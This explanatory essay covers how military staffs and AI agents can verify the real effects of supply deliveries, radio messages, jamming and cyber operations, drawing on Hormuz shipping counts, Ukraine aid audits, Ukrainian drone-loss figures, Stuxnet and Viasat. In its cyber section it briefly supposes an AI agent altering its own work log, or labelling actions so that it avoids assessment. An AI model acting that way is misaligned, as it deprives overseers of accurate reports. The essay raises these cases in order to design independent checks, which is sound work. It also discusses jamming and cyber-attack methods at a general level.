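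Other ships stop broadcasting their positions. The multinational Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) publishes two counts of traffic through Hormuz. In its notice of 12 November, JMIC (2026) reported single to low double digits of crossings a day from independent tracking, and about 34 a day with American help from US Navy data. Later that month, the Navy recorded 128 assisted crossings over four days, while commercial tracking found three others, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026).

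One source counts only ships the US assisted and the other counts only ships it did not, according to a footnote in JMIC's September notice. The smaller, commercial figure therefore cannot confirm or refute the Navy's. The British reporting centre UKMTO said it could not independently verify all the movements the US reported, and many ships had switched off their transponders, according to Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*. They had good reason to, because broadcasting a ship's position makes it easier to attack. A headquarters that orders its ships to transmit so that it can confirm their movements therefore puts them in more danger.

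Shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation for when they cannot trust satellite signals (Harding 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills*). A bearing on a lighthouse gives the crew a position that a false satellite signal cannot change, but headquarters still relies on the crew to report it.

### What "delivered" means in a supply record

Whether cargo arrives often matters more than whether the vehicle carrying it does. Between 2021 and 2023, the United States sent Ukraine billions of dollars' worth of weapons from its own stocks and tracked them in a database called DSCA 1000. In October 2023 the database listed 92 percent of the approved equipment, by value, as delivered, but it had no field for the delivery date.

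GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024) compared the database with other records. GAO took 135 entries from a list of high-priority items kept by the US command in Europe. The database recorded 71 of them (53 percent) as fully delivered while the command was still waiting for confirmation from the logistics centre in Poland. GAO then asked the centre for proof of delivery for 12 records that the database showed as complete and the command did not. Staff there could confirm a handover for only four, and the quantities did not match in any of the four. They could not tell whether the goods in the other eight records had arrived.

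The audit does not show that anyone lost or stole those goods. The auditors chose the 12 records because two lists already conflicted, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole database. American officers who advised the Ukrainians said they had reliable information about what had been delivered, though they admitted weaknesses in the documentation.

Much of the confusion came from the word "delivered". The agency that ran the database used it to mean that Ukrainian officials had taken possession of the goods. The Army usually recorded goods as delivered when they left its storage sites, potentially weeks before they arrived. The Navy did so when they reached a port overseas, and the Marine Corps waited for an email confirming the handover. The Air Force had no standard procedure as of June 2023. An agent that read the database accurately would still have counted departures and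 arrivals together. The services were also supposed to request funds for replacements only after confirmed delivery, so an early entry could release money to replace goods still in transit.

Even after a handover, information from the recipient can be slow to reach the records. Ukrainian troops scanned barcodes on sensitive equipment, but a watchdog found that at one point the United States had not yet uploaded thousands of the scans to a key tracking database (Defense One, *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine*, 2024). Night-vision goggles that went missing in March 2022 were not listed as lost until January 2023. A Ukrainian parliamentarian replied that her country was in a full-scale war and reported losses once it definitely knew of them. That is a fair defence, but it means a record with no reported loss may be ten months out of date.

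Electronic tags can reduce paperwork, but in the 2014 desert test, soldiers reported that they could read cargo tags only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Operators could also create duplicate tags, which made the same cargo appear in different places. DOT&E found that the network received 98.1 percent of the tag messages from the monitored vehicles, so someone who looked only at the network would have thought the system was working well.

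### Vehicles that cannot report

An uncrewed vehicle may have orders to stay silent so that the enemy cannot locate its transmitter. Until it is due to arrive, the silence tells headquarters nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of such vehicles arrive and then send one short signal, and that the signal gets through 80 percent of the time. If headquarters hears nothing, the chance that the vehicle arrived anyway is

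(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10) ≈ 64 percent

An agent that sends a replacement after every missed signal would therefore duplicate a successful delivery nearly two-thirds of the time, which may be acceptable for bandages but not for scarce missiles.

An underwater vehicle's log may record that it reached its destination when it was actually somewhere else. Satellite-navigation signals barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows as it travels. If the error is 0.5 percent of the distance travelled, the vehicle will be a kilometre off after 200 kilometres. It can surface for a satellite fix, but the enemy may then see it.

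If no friendly sensor covers the destination, the only witness may be the person who collects the cargo. That person's message is much better evidence of delivery than the vehicle's log. But an enemy who has captured the person can send the same message, so headquarters needs a way to confirm who sent it.

### A box of radio batteries

At 1600 a platoon on a ridge asks for eight radio batteries because its radio will lose power around midnight. An AI agent at battalion headquarters assigns a 12-kilogram box and a cargo drone, which takes off at 1810. At 1826 the drone's telemetry, the data it sends about itself, shows that it has landed at the right coordinates and released its load.

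If a false navigation signal has shifted the drone's position by 700 metres, the box is in the next valley, but the telemetry looks exactly the same as for a correct delivery. A weight sensor on the drone showing the load fall from 12 kilograms to zero would be good evidence that the box has left the drone, but would not show where.

A weight sensor on the ground is more useful. Suppose the platoon has laid a weighing mat at its own position and connected it to its own radio. The mat registers 12 kilograms at 1826. The agent cannot alter the reading, and the false navigation signal does not affect the mat. The 12 kilograms could be batteries or bottled water, though, and the mat's transmission might reveal the platoon's position.

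At 1835 a soldier opens the box, counts what is in it and sends the count to headquarters before seeing the agent's packing list. The count comes first because a tired soldier who sees "8 batteries" on a screen may press "received" without opening anything. To show that someone has opened the right box, the soldier also reads out a code that storeroom staff placed inside it and did not enter in any system the agent can read.

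In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such flights, telemetry shows that 40 crashed. Checking the mat reveals another 60 that left the box somewhere else with normal telemetry. Checking the contents of the 900 boxes on the mat reveals 30 with the wrong item.

| Evidence the headquarters accepts | Flights counted as delivered | Platoon has the right batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 960 | 870 (91%) |
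| Telemetry and the mat | 900 | 870 (97%) |
| Telemetry, the mat and the soldier's count | 870 | 870 (100%) |

The last row assumes that the soldier never makes a mistake. Even so, a delivery to friendly troops in radio contact is quick and easy to confirm independently, because confirmation adds only nine minutes' delay and takes one person a few minutes.

The platoon may still not have what it needs. The batteries may be flat, or eight may not last until morning. Two soldiers may have been wounded since 1600, and the platoon may now need medical supplies more than a working radio. The agent could deliver every item on the list without learning any of this, because the list records what the platoon wanted more than two hours earlier. If the order was to keep the platoon in radio contact until 0600, headquarters should call the platoon at 0100, when the old batteries would already have run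 out, and again before dawn.

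## Radio messages and jamming

If headquarters calls the platoon at 0100 and nobody answers, the radio's batteries may be flat, the operator may be asleep, a hill may be blocking the signal, or an enemy may be jamming it. If an AI agent made the call, its log would look the same in every case.

### Four effects of one message

A message can have four effects, and each needs different evidence.

| Effect | Evidence that can confirm it | Usual delay |
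|---|---|---|
| The radio emitted the signal | A separate receiver within range | Seconds |
| The recipient's radio received it | An acknowledgement from that radio | Seconds, if the reply gets through |
| The recipient understood it | A read-back, or an answer that depends on the content | A minute or more |
| The recipient acted on it | A sensor that can observe the recipient | Minutes to days |

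Whether a radio transmitted is the easiest thing to confirm. A receiver a few kilometres away can detect the signal. It costs little, and the AI agent doesn't need to control it. The receiver should also decode the message, using keys that a person loaded, because a radio with the wrong encryption key can send a strong signal that the platoon cannot read.

Evidence that a radio message was received has to come from the receiving end. *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a US Army manual on electromagnetic warfare, describes a way to find the lowest usable transmitting power. The operator starts at the lowest setting and raises it until the intended recipient confirms reception. The sender's power meter can't replace that reply because it doesn't measure how much of the signal the terrain has absorbed.

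Many radios acknowledge messages automatically, which shows that the message reached a machine but not that anyone has read it. In a read-back, the soldier repeats the order, but soldiers can do this without understanding it. A better test is to ask a question that the soldier must use the order to work out. If the order gave a departure time and a route, for example, the question could be "When will you reach the bridge?" None of these checks shows whether the soldier then obeys.

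Each reply also puts the sender at risk. According to *ATP 3-12.3*, the greatest threat to tactical command communications is an enemy who uses electromagnetic warfare equipment to locate and target them. A headquarters that requires troops to acknowledge every weather report therefore exposes them to this threat for very little benefit.

### The two generals problem

Acknowledgements have a limit that better radios cannot remove. Suppose two companies are to attack the command post from opposite sides at 0300. They would win together, but either would suffer heavy losses if it attacked alone. They can communicate only by messages that may not arrive.

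The western company sends "attack at 0300". It cannot safely attack until it knows that the eastern company has the message, so the eastern company acknowledges. But the eastern company doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it didn't, the western company will stay put, and the eastern company would attack alone. The western company can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it doesn't know whether that arrived, and every further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same doubt.

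Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and a short proof shows that no finite exchange solves it:

1. Assume that some procedure with a limited number of messages works, meaning that it sometimes leads both companies to attack and never leads one to attack alone.
2. Among all the cases in which both attack, take the one in which the fewest messages arrive. Call the sender of the last message to arrive A, and its recipient B.
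3. Change one thing: this last message does not arrive, and neither does anything sent after it. A has received exactly the same messages as before, so A still attacks.
4. The procedure never lets one company attack alone, so B must attack too, without the last message.
5. Both companies now attack after one fewer message has arrived, which contradicts step 2.

The companies can avoid this problem only if both attack even when no message arrives. The eastern company would then attack whether or not anyone had sent the order, so the messages would serve no purpose.

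The proof shows that the two sides cannot both be certain. They can still make the chance of failure very small, and practical procedures are designed to do this.

### Acknowledgements in practice

Senders usually repeat a message until they receive an acknowledgement or reach a limit. Suppose headquarters sends an order to one company up to five times, and each transmission in either direction has an 80 percent chance of getting through. The order fails to arrive in about 3 cases in 10,000 (0.2⁵). Headquarters gets no acknowledgement in about 60 cases in 10,000 (0.36⁵), because the order and the acknowledgement must both get through on the same attempt. So when headquarters hears nothing after five attempts, the order has arrived about 95 percent of the time.

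That conclusion depends on the failures being unrelated. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the company's radio is out of action, the probability that the order arrived, given the same silence, is only about 22 percent. A jammer can also affect the two directions differently, because it interferes with receivers. One close to the company may block the order, while one close to headquarters may block the replies but let every order through.

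Repeating an order can lead the recipient to carry it out more than once. If an agent sends "fire six rounds" three times because the acknowledgements went missing, the gun crew may fire 18. Numbering each order fixes this, since the crew can ignore a number it has already acted on. Orders can also be worded so that repeats do no harm, as in "hold the bridge until 0600".

A commander can also decide in advance what troops should do if they hear nothing. In the generator case, headquarters may learn shortly before 0300 that the enemy command post still has power and the raid must be called off. If the troops have orders to attack unless recalled, and the recall doesn't reach them, they will attack a working command post. If they may attack only after receiving a code word, the worst result of a missing message is a lost opportunity. Neither rule lets both headquarters and the troops be certain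 whether the attack will go ahead, but the code word makes the more likely communication failure much less dangerous. It would be the wrong rule for troops whose absence would leave another unit exposed.

### Broadcasts to submarines

Some recipients, such as submerged submarines, should not reply at all. Seawater blocks ordinary radio waves, so a submarine has to raise an antenna or float a buoy to use them, and either can reveal it. Very low frequency signals reach roughly 15 to 40 metres down, so the crew can receive messages without surfacing. From 1989 to 2004, the US Navy also operated transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan at 76 hertz, which reaches deeper but carries only short coded texts, very slowly. Transmitting at these frequencies requires antennas far too large for a submarine to carry, so the crew cannot answer the same way.

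A receiver on shore can confirm that a broadcast to a submarine went out and was readable at the receiver's location. Headquarters can then repeat the broadcast. If the crew has a 70 percent chance of receiving each of six broadcasts, the chance of receiving at least one is 99.9 percent, provided the misses are unrelated. But if there is a 3 percent chance that the submarine's antenna is broken, no number of repeats can raise that chance above 97 percent.

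Numbering the broadcasts lets the crew detect missed messages, but headquarters still does not learn which ones arrived. A crew that receives messages 41 and 43 knows that it missed 42 and can wait for the repeat.

When a crew must report, it can do so more safely, but with a delay, by releasing a buoy that transmits later. One commercial model sends up to two minutes of speech after a delay of up to 99 hours, then sinks itself. After the full delay, a submarine travelling at five knots could be more than 900 kilometres away. Headquarters would have good evidence that the crew had received its orders, but would get it about four days late. Until such evidence arrives, an agent can accurately report only that it sent the broadcast and that the shore station received it.

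### What a jamming crew can measure

Jamming targets someone else's receiver, and its owner has good reason to keep its condition secret. A jamming crew can drown the wanted signal in noise or, as with spoofed navigation, feed the receiver false signals, such as radar echoes from an aircraft that isn't there. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) also describes decoy jammers, which are designed to look more like the target to an enemy radar than the real target does.

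The jamming crew can measure its own power, frequency and transmission time. The effect depends on how strong the jamming is at the enemy's antenna compared with the signal the enemy wants. In open country, with similar antennas, the ratio is roughly

J/S = (jammer power / radio power) × (distance from radio to receiver / distance from jammer to receiver)²

Suppose a 100-watt jammer is 10 kilometres from an enemy company, and all the enemy's radios transmit at 10 watts. When the company receives a message from a command post 8 kilometres away, the jamming is 10 × (8/10)² = 6.4 times as strong as the message. When the message comes from another radio in the company 500 metres away, the jamming is only 10 × (0.5/10)² = 0.025 times as strong, which is barely noticeable. *ATP 3-12.3* illustrates the same situation, in which the company's members can still talk to each other but not to their command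 post. The manual calls it a common misperception that jammers affect every emitter on the battlefield.

To set its jammer's power correctly, a crew would need to know how strong the wanted signal is at the enemy's receiver. According to *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015), a jammer can rarely obtain this figure in practice because it varies over time, so researchers treat a jammer with this information mainly as an ideal benchmark. The survey also considers a link whose signal has already faded so much that the receiver cannot decode the message even with the jammer off. A crew that switched its jammer on at that moment could easily claim a success.

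The best data on the effect are inside the victim's network. In *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025), experimenters jammed their own mobile network and found that the statistics of its acknowledgement messages changed significantly. Their software assumed jamming when the share of failed data blocks rose above a threshold, which they could calibrate while the jammer was off. If the threshold was too low, ordinary changes in reception caused false alarms. In the test scenario, the chance of detection exceeded 50 percent for both kinds of jamming they tried. That is a modest result for a network with full access to its own records, which an outside crew would not have.

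Jamming's interference with friendly radios is easier to confirm than its effect on the enemy, because friendly operators will report it. An AI agent controlling a jammer could therefore learn quickly that it was harming its own side while still having to guess how it was affecting the enemy.

### Signs from the enemy's side

*ATP 3-12.3* provides for an assessment after an electronic attack, in which crews may use signals intelligence or other listening equipment to judge the result. This equipment picks up what the enemy transmits, so the analyst has to infer what the enemy's receivers can no longer pick up. The jamming may also drown out the signal for the listeners, so the manual calls for close coordination between them and the jammer's operators. Crews sometimes pause the jamming briefly to listen.

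An enemy network that moves to a new frequency just after the jamming starts has probably had trouble with the old one. Operators' repeated requests to resend messages are stronger evidence of trouble. Another sign is a radar losing track of an aircraft and the missile it was guiding then missing. But each sign can have other explanations. A frequency change may be scheduled, and a missile can miss because of a fault.

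The enemy can also stage most of these signs. Operators can complain over the radio about interference while the real orders travel by cable, to keep the jammer busy on a frequency they don't need. Or they can hide the fact that jamming is working by sending meaningless traffic as if nothing had happened. A battery that stops firing while aircraft bomb it is more convincing evidence, because few commanders would let their battery be bombed to maintain a bluff.

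Deception is harder to assess than noise jamming. If it works, the enemy's operators see a normal picture and have no reason to behave oddly. A missile fired at a false aircraft is good evidence that someone believed it was real. But an enemy who has seen through the deception can pretend to be fooled, perhaps by firing a few cheap missiles, and save the advantage for later.

Switching the jammer on and off can help establish whether it is causing the enemy's requests for repeats. Suppose a crew divides 40 minutes into 20 equal intervals and picks ten at random for jamming. A listening post far enough from the jammer to hear the enemy throughout picks up requests for repeats in nine of the jammed intervals and two of the others. If jamming made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. The test rules out a badly placed antenna or a failing radio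 fairly well. It does not rule out the enemy faking the requests, because the enemy can also tell when the jammer is on. The test also gives the enemy 20 minutes of clear communication.

IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian navigation system that uses a camera and a neural network to keep a drone on its mission when all its radio and satellite-navigation links are jammed. Someone who proved that such a drone's links had failed would still know little about where it was going.

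### Ukraine's "lost" drones

Ukraine has published figures that come close to a running assessment of jamming. Its forces jam or falsify the navigation signals of Russian Shahed attack drones, and its Air Force began to report some drones each morning as "location lost". According to the Air Force, the term means that a drone disappeared from radar while air surveillance units were tracking it, usually because it had run out of fuel or crashed due to electronic warfare (Romanenko, 2024, *Russians increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds, Air Force reports*).

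The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, attributed these losses to jamming. It calculated that the share of drones lost rose from 22 percent on 2 October 2024 to 45 percent on the night of 1–2 December, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. An Air Force spokesman said in OBOZ.UA's *Locationally lost drone* (2024) that poor manufacture could also cause a loss. The table adds two nights from 2025, reported by Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* and Janes.

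| Date | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" | Share "lost" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% | Ukrinform |
| 4–5 October 2024 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 77% | Romanenko |
| 29 November 2024 | 132 | 88 | 41 | 31% | OBOZ.UA |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% | Ukrinform |
| 6–7 May 2025 | 187 | 81 | 64 | 34% | Euromaidan Press |
| 16–17 June 2025 | 440 | 262 | 166 | 38% | Janes |

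The upward trend depends on which nights one compares. Three days after the institute's first date, the share was 77 percent, although that was a small attack. The mix of drones had also changed, because the December total included decoys. Some of these were probably Gerberas, cheap foam drones that may crash on their own. About 40 percent of the drones launched in late 2025 were decoys. If that was also true on the December night, about 44 were decoys. Jamming could have brought down all 50 "lost" drones if none of the decoys crashed on their own, but at most six if all 44 did.

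The wording used for missing drones changed in spring 2025. An Interfax-Ukraine headline on 12 April described 24 drones as "lost from location", while headlines in early May called the missing drones decoys or imitators. Yet the Air Force had told Romanenko that every drone is just a dot on the screen, and that only the wreckage shows what it was. A decoy that fell by itself could therefore be counted as a jamming success under the earlier wording, while the later wording could leave out a real success if a jammed Shahed with a live warhead fell into a lake and was listed as a decoy.

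By 25 August 2025, Ukraine's Air Force was giving one combined figure of 76 drones "shot down/suppressed" out of 104, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Nobody can tell from that figure how many drones were jammed. A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* also credited aircraft, missiles, electronic warfare and other units together.

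Hits on the ground are better evidence of whether the whole defence works. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 7,263 hits from 54,538 launches in 2025. Hits rose from 3.4 percent of launches in January to 17.3 percent in December. Anokhin attributes the rise to new antennas that resist jamming, shorter routes, onboard cameras and the number of drones. The paper's table counts every drone that did not hit as an interception, so it cannot show how much the antennas mattered.

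A drone's flight path can be more specific evidence of jamming than its disappearance. Jammed Shaheds may fly in circles or turn back toward Russia or Belarus, an expert told Kyiv Post, and running out of fuel would explain neither. They can also drift up to 5 kilometres for every 100 they fly, which endangers whatever is in their path. One turned around and hit a high-rise in the Russian city of Belgorod. The jamming had clearly changed that drone's course, but it put the people in the building in danger.

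Ukraine has since improved its records. Drones that crossed a region without hitting anything could previously go uncounted, and regional commanders were glad not to be blamed for them. The Air Force now counts the drones entering and leaving each region, its deputy commander said in an interview reported by Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). Ukrainian forces also review the drones' routes and the performance of their own electronic warfare systems after each large attack, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*.

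Microphones offer a check that doesn't depend on radar. Ukraine reportedly had more than 14,000 acoustic sensors by 2025, at $400 to $1,000 each. They track drones by the sound of their engines, so they can help show where one went down after it disappeared from radar. Someone still has to inspect the wreck. If there is fuel left in the tank, the drone did not crash because it ran out, and jamming becomes a more likely cause.

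## Cyber operations

A cyber operation changes data or commands inside a computer, and someone standing next to the machine may notice nothing, whereas a drone brought down by jamming leaves wreckage to inspect. How hard the change is to confirm depends mostly on who owns the computer. A force can install sensors anywhere on its own network and test the result as often as it wants. On an adversary's network, operators often see the effect only through the access they used to cause it, and the adversary can close that access or feed them false information through it.

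### On a force's own networks

Suppose headquarters tells an AI agent to install a security update on 10,000 of its own computers, and the installation tool reports success on 9,900. That figure doesn't confirm how many computers are protected, because some may have downloaded the update without restarting, and others may be missing from the tool's list. So a separate team picks 300 computers at random and scans them for the weakness the update should have removed. If the scan finds it on 12, about 400 computers on the network are probably still exposed, compared with the 100 failures the tool reported. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is between roughly 230 and 690. This check could take an afternoon and uses none of the tool's data.

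*Measuring Cyber Operations Effectiveness* (Neace, 2014), a US Air Force staff college paper, argues that defence may be the easiest kind of cyber work to measure, because staff can compare a device's settings with a recorded baseline. It recommends using a separate program for the audit, since a skilled attacker may alter what the management screens display, and running penetration tests, in which a hired team tries to break in. An AI agent with administrator rights may be able to change the log of its own work, so the log should be kept on a machine the agent cannot write to, and the scanning team should use its own list of computers.

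Administrators and users can also disagree about whether a system works. Neace gives the example of a server that is running while a user in Colorado Springs waits for an email from Washington that never arrives. Many companies aim for 99.999 percent availability, which allows 5.26 minutes of downtime a year, but a monitor that checks only whether the server is running would not count the lost email as downtime. A better monitor would send a test message from Washington every minute and record which ones reach Colorado Springs.

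Removing an intruder is harder to confirm than installing an update. Defenders can show that one malicious file is gone, but they can't easily show that the intruder has no other way in. They can at least measure how well they search by having colleagues hide harmless test files on the network. If the search finds 45 of 50, it detects about 90 percent of files that are as easy to find as those. A capable intruder's files will probably be harder to find, so the search is likely to detect a smaller share of them.

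### Through the attacker's own access

*Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, a 2026 conference paper by Easttom, describes access to an adversary's network as perishable, because the owner may detect it, repair the weakness behind it, change passwords or rearrange the network. The paper cites data from the telecoms company Verizon on devices at the edge of company networks. Owners fully repaired only about 54 percent of the known weaknesses in these devices, and the median repair took 32 days. Those figures come from ordinary data breaches, and a military network may be better or worse defended. Still, an operator who plans to check the network again in three months can't assume that the access will still work.

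The attack itself may end the access. If an operator tries to disable a server and the connection then goes dead, the server may have failed. But the owner may also have noticed the intrusion and unplugged the machine, or routine maintenance may have cut the connection. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of such attacks work, that the connection dies after 95 percent of successes, and that it also dies after 50 percent of failures. The chance that an attack with a dead connection worked is

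(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50) ≈ 74 percent

The silence raises confidence only from 60 to 74 percent, which is still well short of "confirmed".

A live connection can mislead too. If the agent orders the command post's circuit breaker to open, the report that the breaker has opened comes from the enemy's computer. The breaker's mechanism may be stuck, or defenders who noticed the intrusion may have moved the agent to a decoy system that controls nothing. Easttom notes that some effects also fail silently, for instance when they depend on exact timing or a particular software version.

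Easttom offers a rough formula for deciding whether an operation is worth attempting:

expected utility ≈ P(access) × P(effect, given access) × value of the effect − (risk of exposure + risk of spread + risk of escalation) × cost

He presents this as a way to make planners state their assumptions, not as a prediction. If the chance of gaining access is 70 percent and the chance of achieving the effect once inside is 60 percent, the operation has a 42 percent chance of working. Operators can check the first figure themselves because they can see whether they have access. But if nobody confirms effects, the 60 percent remains a guess even after a hundred operations. Easttom proposes recording access, effects and harm to third parties separately, which would make it less likely that a long stay in an enemy network is mistaken for an effect.

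### Categories of effect

Under US joint doctrine, a cyberattack can deny an adversary the use of data or a system by degrading, disrupting or destroying it. An attacker can also manipulate the data or system, which may leave the system running normally on false information. The table applies these terms to an enemy database that assigns supply trucks to depots.

| Effect | Meaning | Possible sign outside the network |
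|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Works at reduced capacity | Trucks leave at half the usual rate |
| Disrupted | Stops completely for a time | Clerks use telephones and paper, then return to the system |
| Destroyed | Cannot be restored | The owner installs a replacement |
| Manipulated | Contains or produces false information | Trucks arrive at the wrong depots |

The first three differ mainly in how much stops and for how long, so an observer needs to watch for a while to tell them apart. At first, a disrupted database looks the same as a destroyed one. Manipulation is harder to detect from outside because it works only if nobody complains. A few trucks arriving at the wrong depot could be the result of manipulation or of a driver getting lost.

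The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in their 2019 instruction that effects without physical damage may be delayed and hard to recognise. They told analysts to use all sources of intelligence to judge how well a target still functions. Several of these sources, such as imagery and informants, require no access to the target's network. The Joint Chiefs also asked those who develop a target to record in advance which signs would show an effect. For the truck database, this record would include how many trucks each depot normally receives and how many normally go astray.

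### The matrix that the Joint Staff removed

The same 2019 instruction contained a "Cyberspace Assessment Determination Matrix", which told planners when a cyber operation needed an assessment at all. The Joint Staff removed it from the 2021 edition. In simplified form, it read:

| Operation | Intended effect | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, whether offensive or in response to an attack | Degrade, disrupt or manipulate temporarily | Optional report on temporary effects |
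| The same | Destroy, damage or manipulate permanently | Battle damage assessment required |
| Information operation | No denial | Not applicable |

The matrix sorted operations by how long the effect was meant to last, which is a poor guide to how much a commander needs to know. If a raid depends on the command post losing power from 0300 to 0400, the matrix would have made assessing the attack on its electrical controls optional because the effect is temporary, but sending soldiers in without an assessment could get them killed. A temporary outage also leaves less evidence, so staff who don't check during that hour may never find out whether it happened.

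Manipulation appeared in both of the first two rows, and an attacker often can't know in advance which one applies. A false entry in a database lasts until somebody notices it, whether that takes an hour or several years. An agent that followed the matrix literally could label most of its actions temporary and never have to produce an assessment. The rule had a practical purpose, because analysts are scarce and many brief disruptions don't matter much. But a rule based on what depends on the result would save analysts' time with less risk.

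### Stuxnet and the inspectors' counts

Probably starting in 2009, the computer program Stuxnet attacked the centrifuge controls at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Neace, citing the engineer Ralph Langner, recounts that the management screens in the control room showed normal operation and that physical inspection revealed the damage.

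Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting Natanz to monitor its uranium, not to look for a cyberattack, and the agency published their centrifuge counts about every three months. They counted 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009, 3,936 in November and 3,772 at the end of January 2010, a fall of 23 percent. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, or roughly one in nine of those installed.

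The counts are strong evidence that centrifuges stopped, because they came from people whom neither the attackers nor the plant's software controlled. They are weaker evidence of the cause, since Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage and the operators may have shut some down for repairs. The link to Stuxnet became much more convincing after a security company in Belarus found the program in June 2010 and analysts read its code. The code dealt with machines in groups of 164, the size of the groups at Natanz. Outsiders could therefore see the drop within months but needed about a year to explain it well.

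Even then, the effect on Iran's nuclear programme was uncertain, because the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during 2010 but might have risen faster without the attack. An attacker who wanted to break centrifuges could count the operation as a success, but judging whether it left Iran with less enriched uranium would require an estimate of how much the plant would otherwise have made.

### The Viasat outage

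On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled modems on Viasat's satellite internet network. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The company saw large numbers of modems drop off its network over about 45 minutes.

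Confirmation can hardly come faster than this, but the victim held the evidence. The attackers could have learned of the outage from customers' complaints and from companies that measure internet traffic, without keeping access to the network. Few attacks on a closed military network would be so visible to outsiders.

The damage is also hard to classify using doctrine's categories. Viasat said the modems could not reach the network but were "not permanently unusable", which makes them disrupted. But it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online quickly, and a customer waiting for one might reasonably have called the old modem destroyed.

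Six months later, outsiders still had conflicting accounts of how the outage had affected Ukraine's defence. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. In September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite link as a backup. The later account implies a much smaller military effect. It may well be correct, but Ukraine also had good reason not to tell Russia that the attack had worked. As with the generator, even an exact count of the disabled modems wouldn't show how many other ways the army had to send orders.

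### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, US Cyber Command began Operation Glowing Symphony, an attack on the Islamic State's online media. The command's own reviews, now partly declassified, show how an attacker judged its work. Planning charts from U.S. Cyber Command (2016) used separate frameworks to assess whether the force had completed its tasks and whether the operation had been effective.

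The command could judge more firmly whether it had carried out its tasks. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING* rated task execution green, meaning successful, with only two of the evaluated indicators at amber. It said one of the amber indicators had not harmed the mission. The command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING* also rated two indicators amber. The government blacked out the figures behind these ratings, so outsiders can't tell how close an indicator was to a different rating.

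The 30-day review was more cautious about the operation's effect. U.S. Cyber Command judged that the operation had taken up the Islamic State's time and resources, but found the full impact on its media "difficult to assess comprehensively". A partly redacted passage suggests that something else was performing similar functions for the group. By 120 days, U.S. Cyber Command was reporting a "significant reduction" and citing intercepted signals as evidence of disruption inside the organisation.

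To prepare for the assessment, the command briefed US intelligence agencies on the plan before the operation so that they could focus their collection on the operation's effects. But the force that ran the operation also assessed it, as Patriot officials did with their own interceptions in 1991, and here the public can't inspect the evidence. Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim 'success' in hacking ISIS* (2020) reported the findings more than three years after the operation began, from documents that were still heavily redacted.

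Research outside the government gives the claim some support. *Joint Task Force ARES Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018), from the nongovernmental National Security Archive, compared the declassified records with work by George Washington University's Program on Extremism, which had found a "sizable downtick" in the group's activity. The archive thought this allowed only a partial and preliminary judgement. One reason for caution is that Cyber Command had coordinated the operation with the ground offensive in Mosul. Losing buildings and staff in that offensive could also have reduced how much the group's media offices published.

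Cyber Command recommended that later operations use measures of effectiveness based on what intelligence agencies already know, or are likely to learn, about the adversary's activities. This prevents planners from promising a result that nobody can observe, but it could also tempt them to choose an effect because it is easy to count. For example, the number of videos published in a week is easier to obtain than the number of people those videos persuaded to join.

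The three cases differ most in who held the evidence:

| Case | Who had the best evidence | What it consisted of | Delay | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | IAEA inspectors | Centrifuge counts | Months, and about a year to identify the cause | How many centrifuges the program broke |
| Viasat | The network's owner | Modems dropping offline | Minutes | The effect on Ukrainian command |
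| Glowing Symphony | Cyber Command and intelligence agencies | Task records and intercepted signals | Reviews at 30 and 120 days | How much of the decline the operation caused |

Outsiders can follow the evidence of what the attacks on Natanz and Viasat did. That evidence came from people who were counting machines for their own reasons before the attacks. A planner who wants others to be able to confirm a cyber effect could start by finding someone who already counts something the attack would change.

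### Spread and late effects

A sensor on the target can confirm the intended effect but miss harm elsewhere. The attack on Viasat's modems also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although the turbines kept turning. Stuxnet had reached about 100,000 computers by late September 2010, according to the security company Symantec, and about 40 percent were outside Iran. It did little damage to these computers because it was written to act only on particular equipment. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which Easttom uses as an example of spread, had no such limit. It was aimed at Ukraine but quickly disrupted companies around the world.

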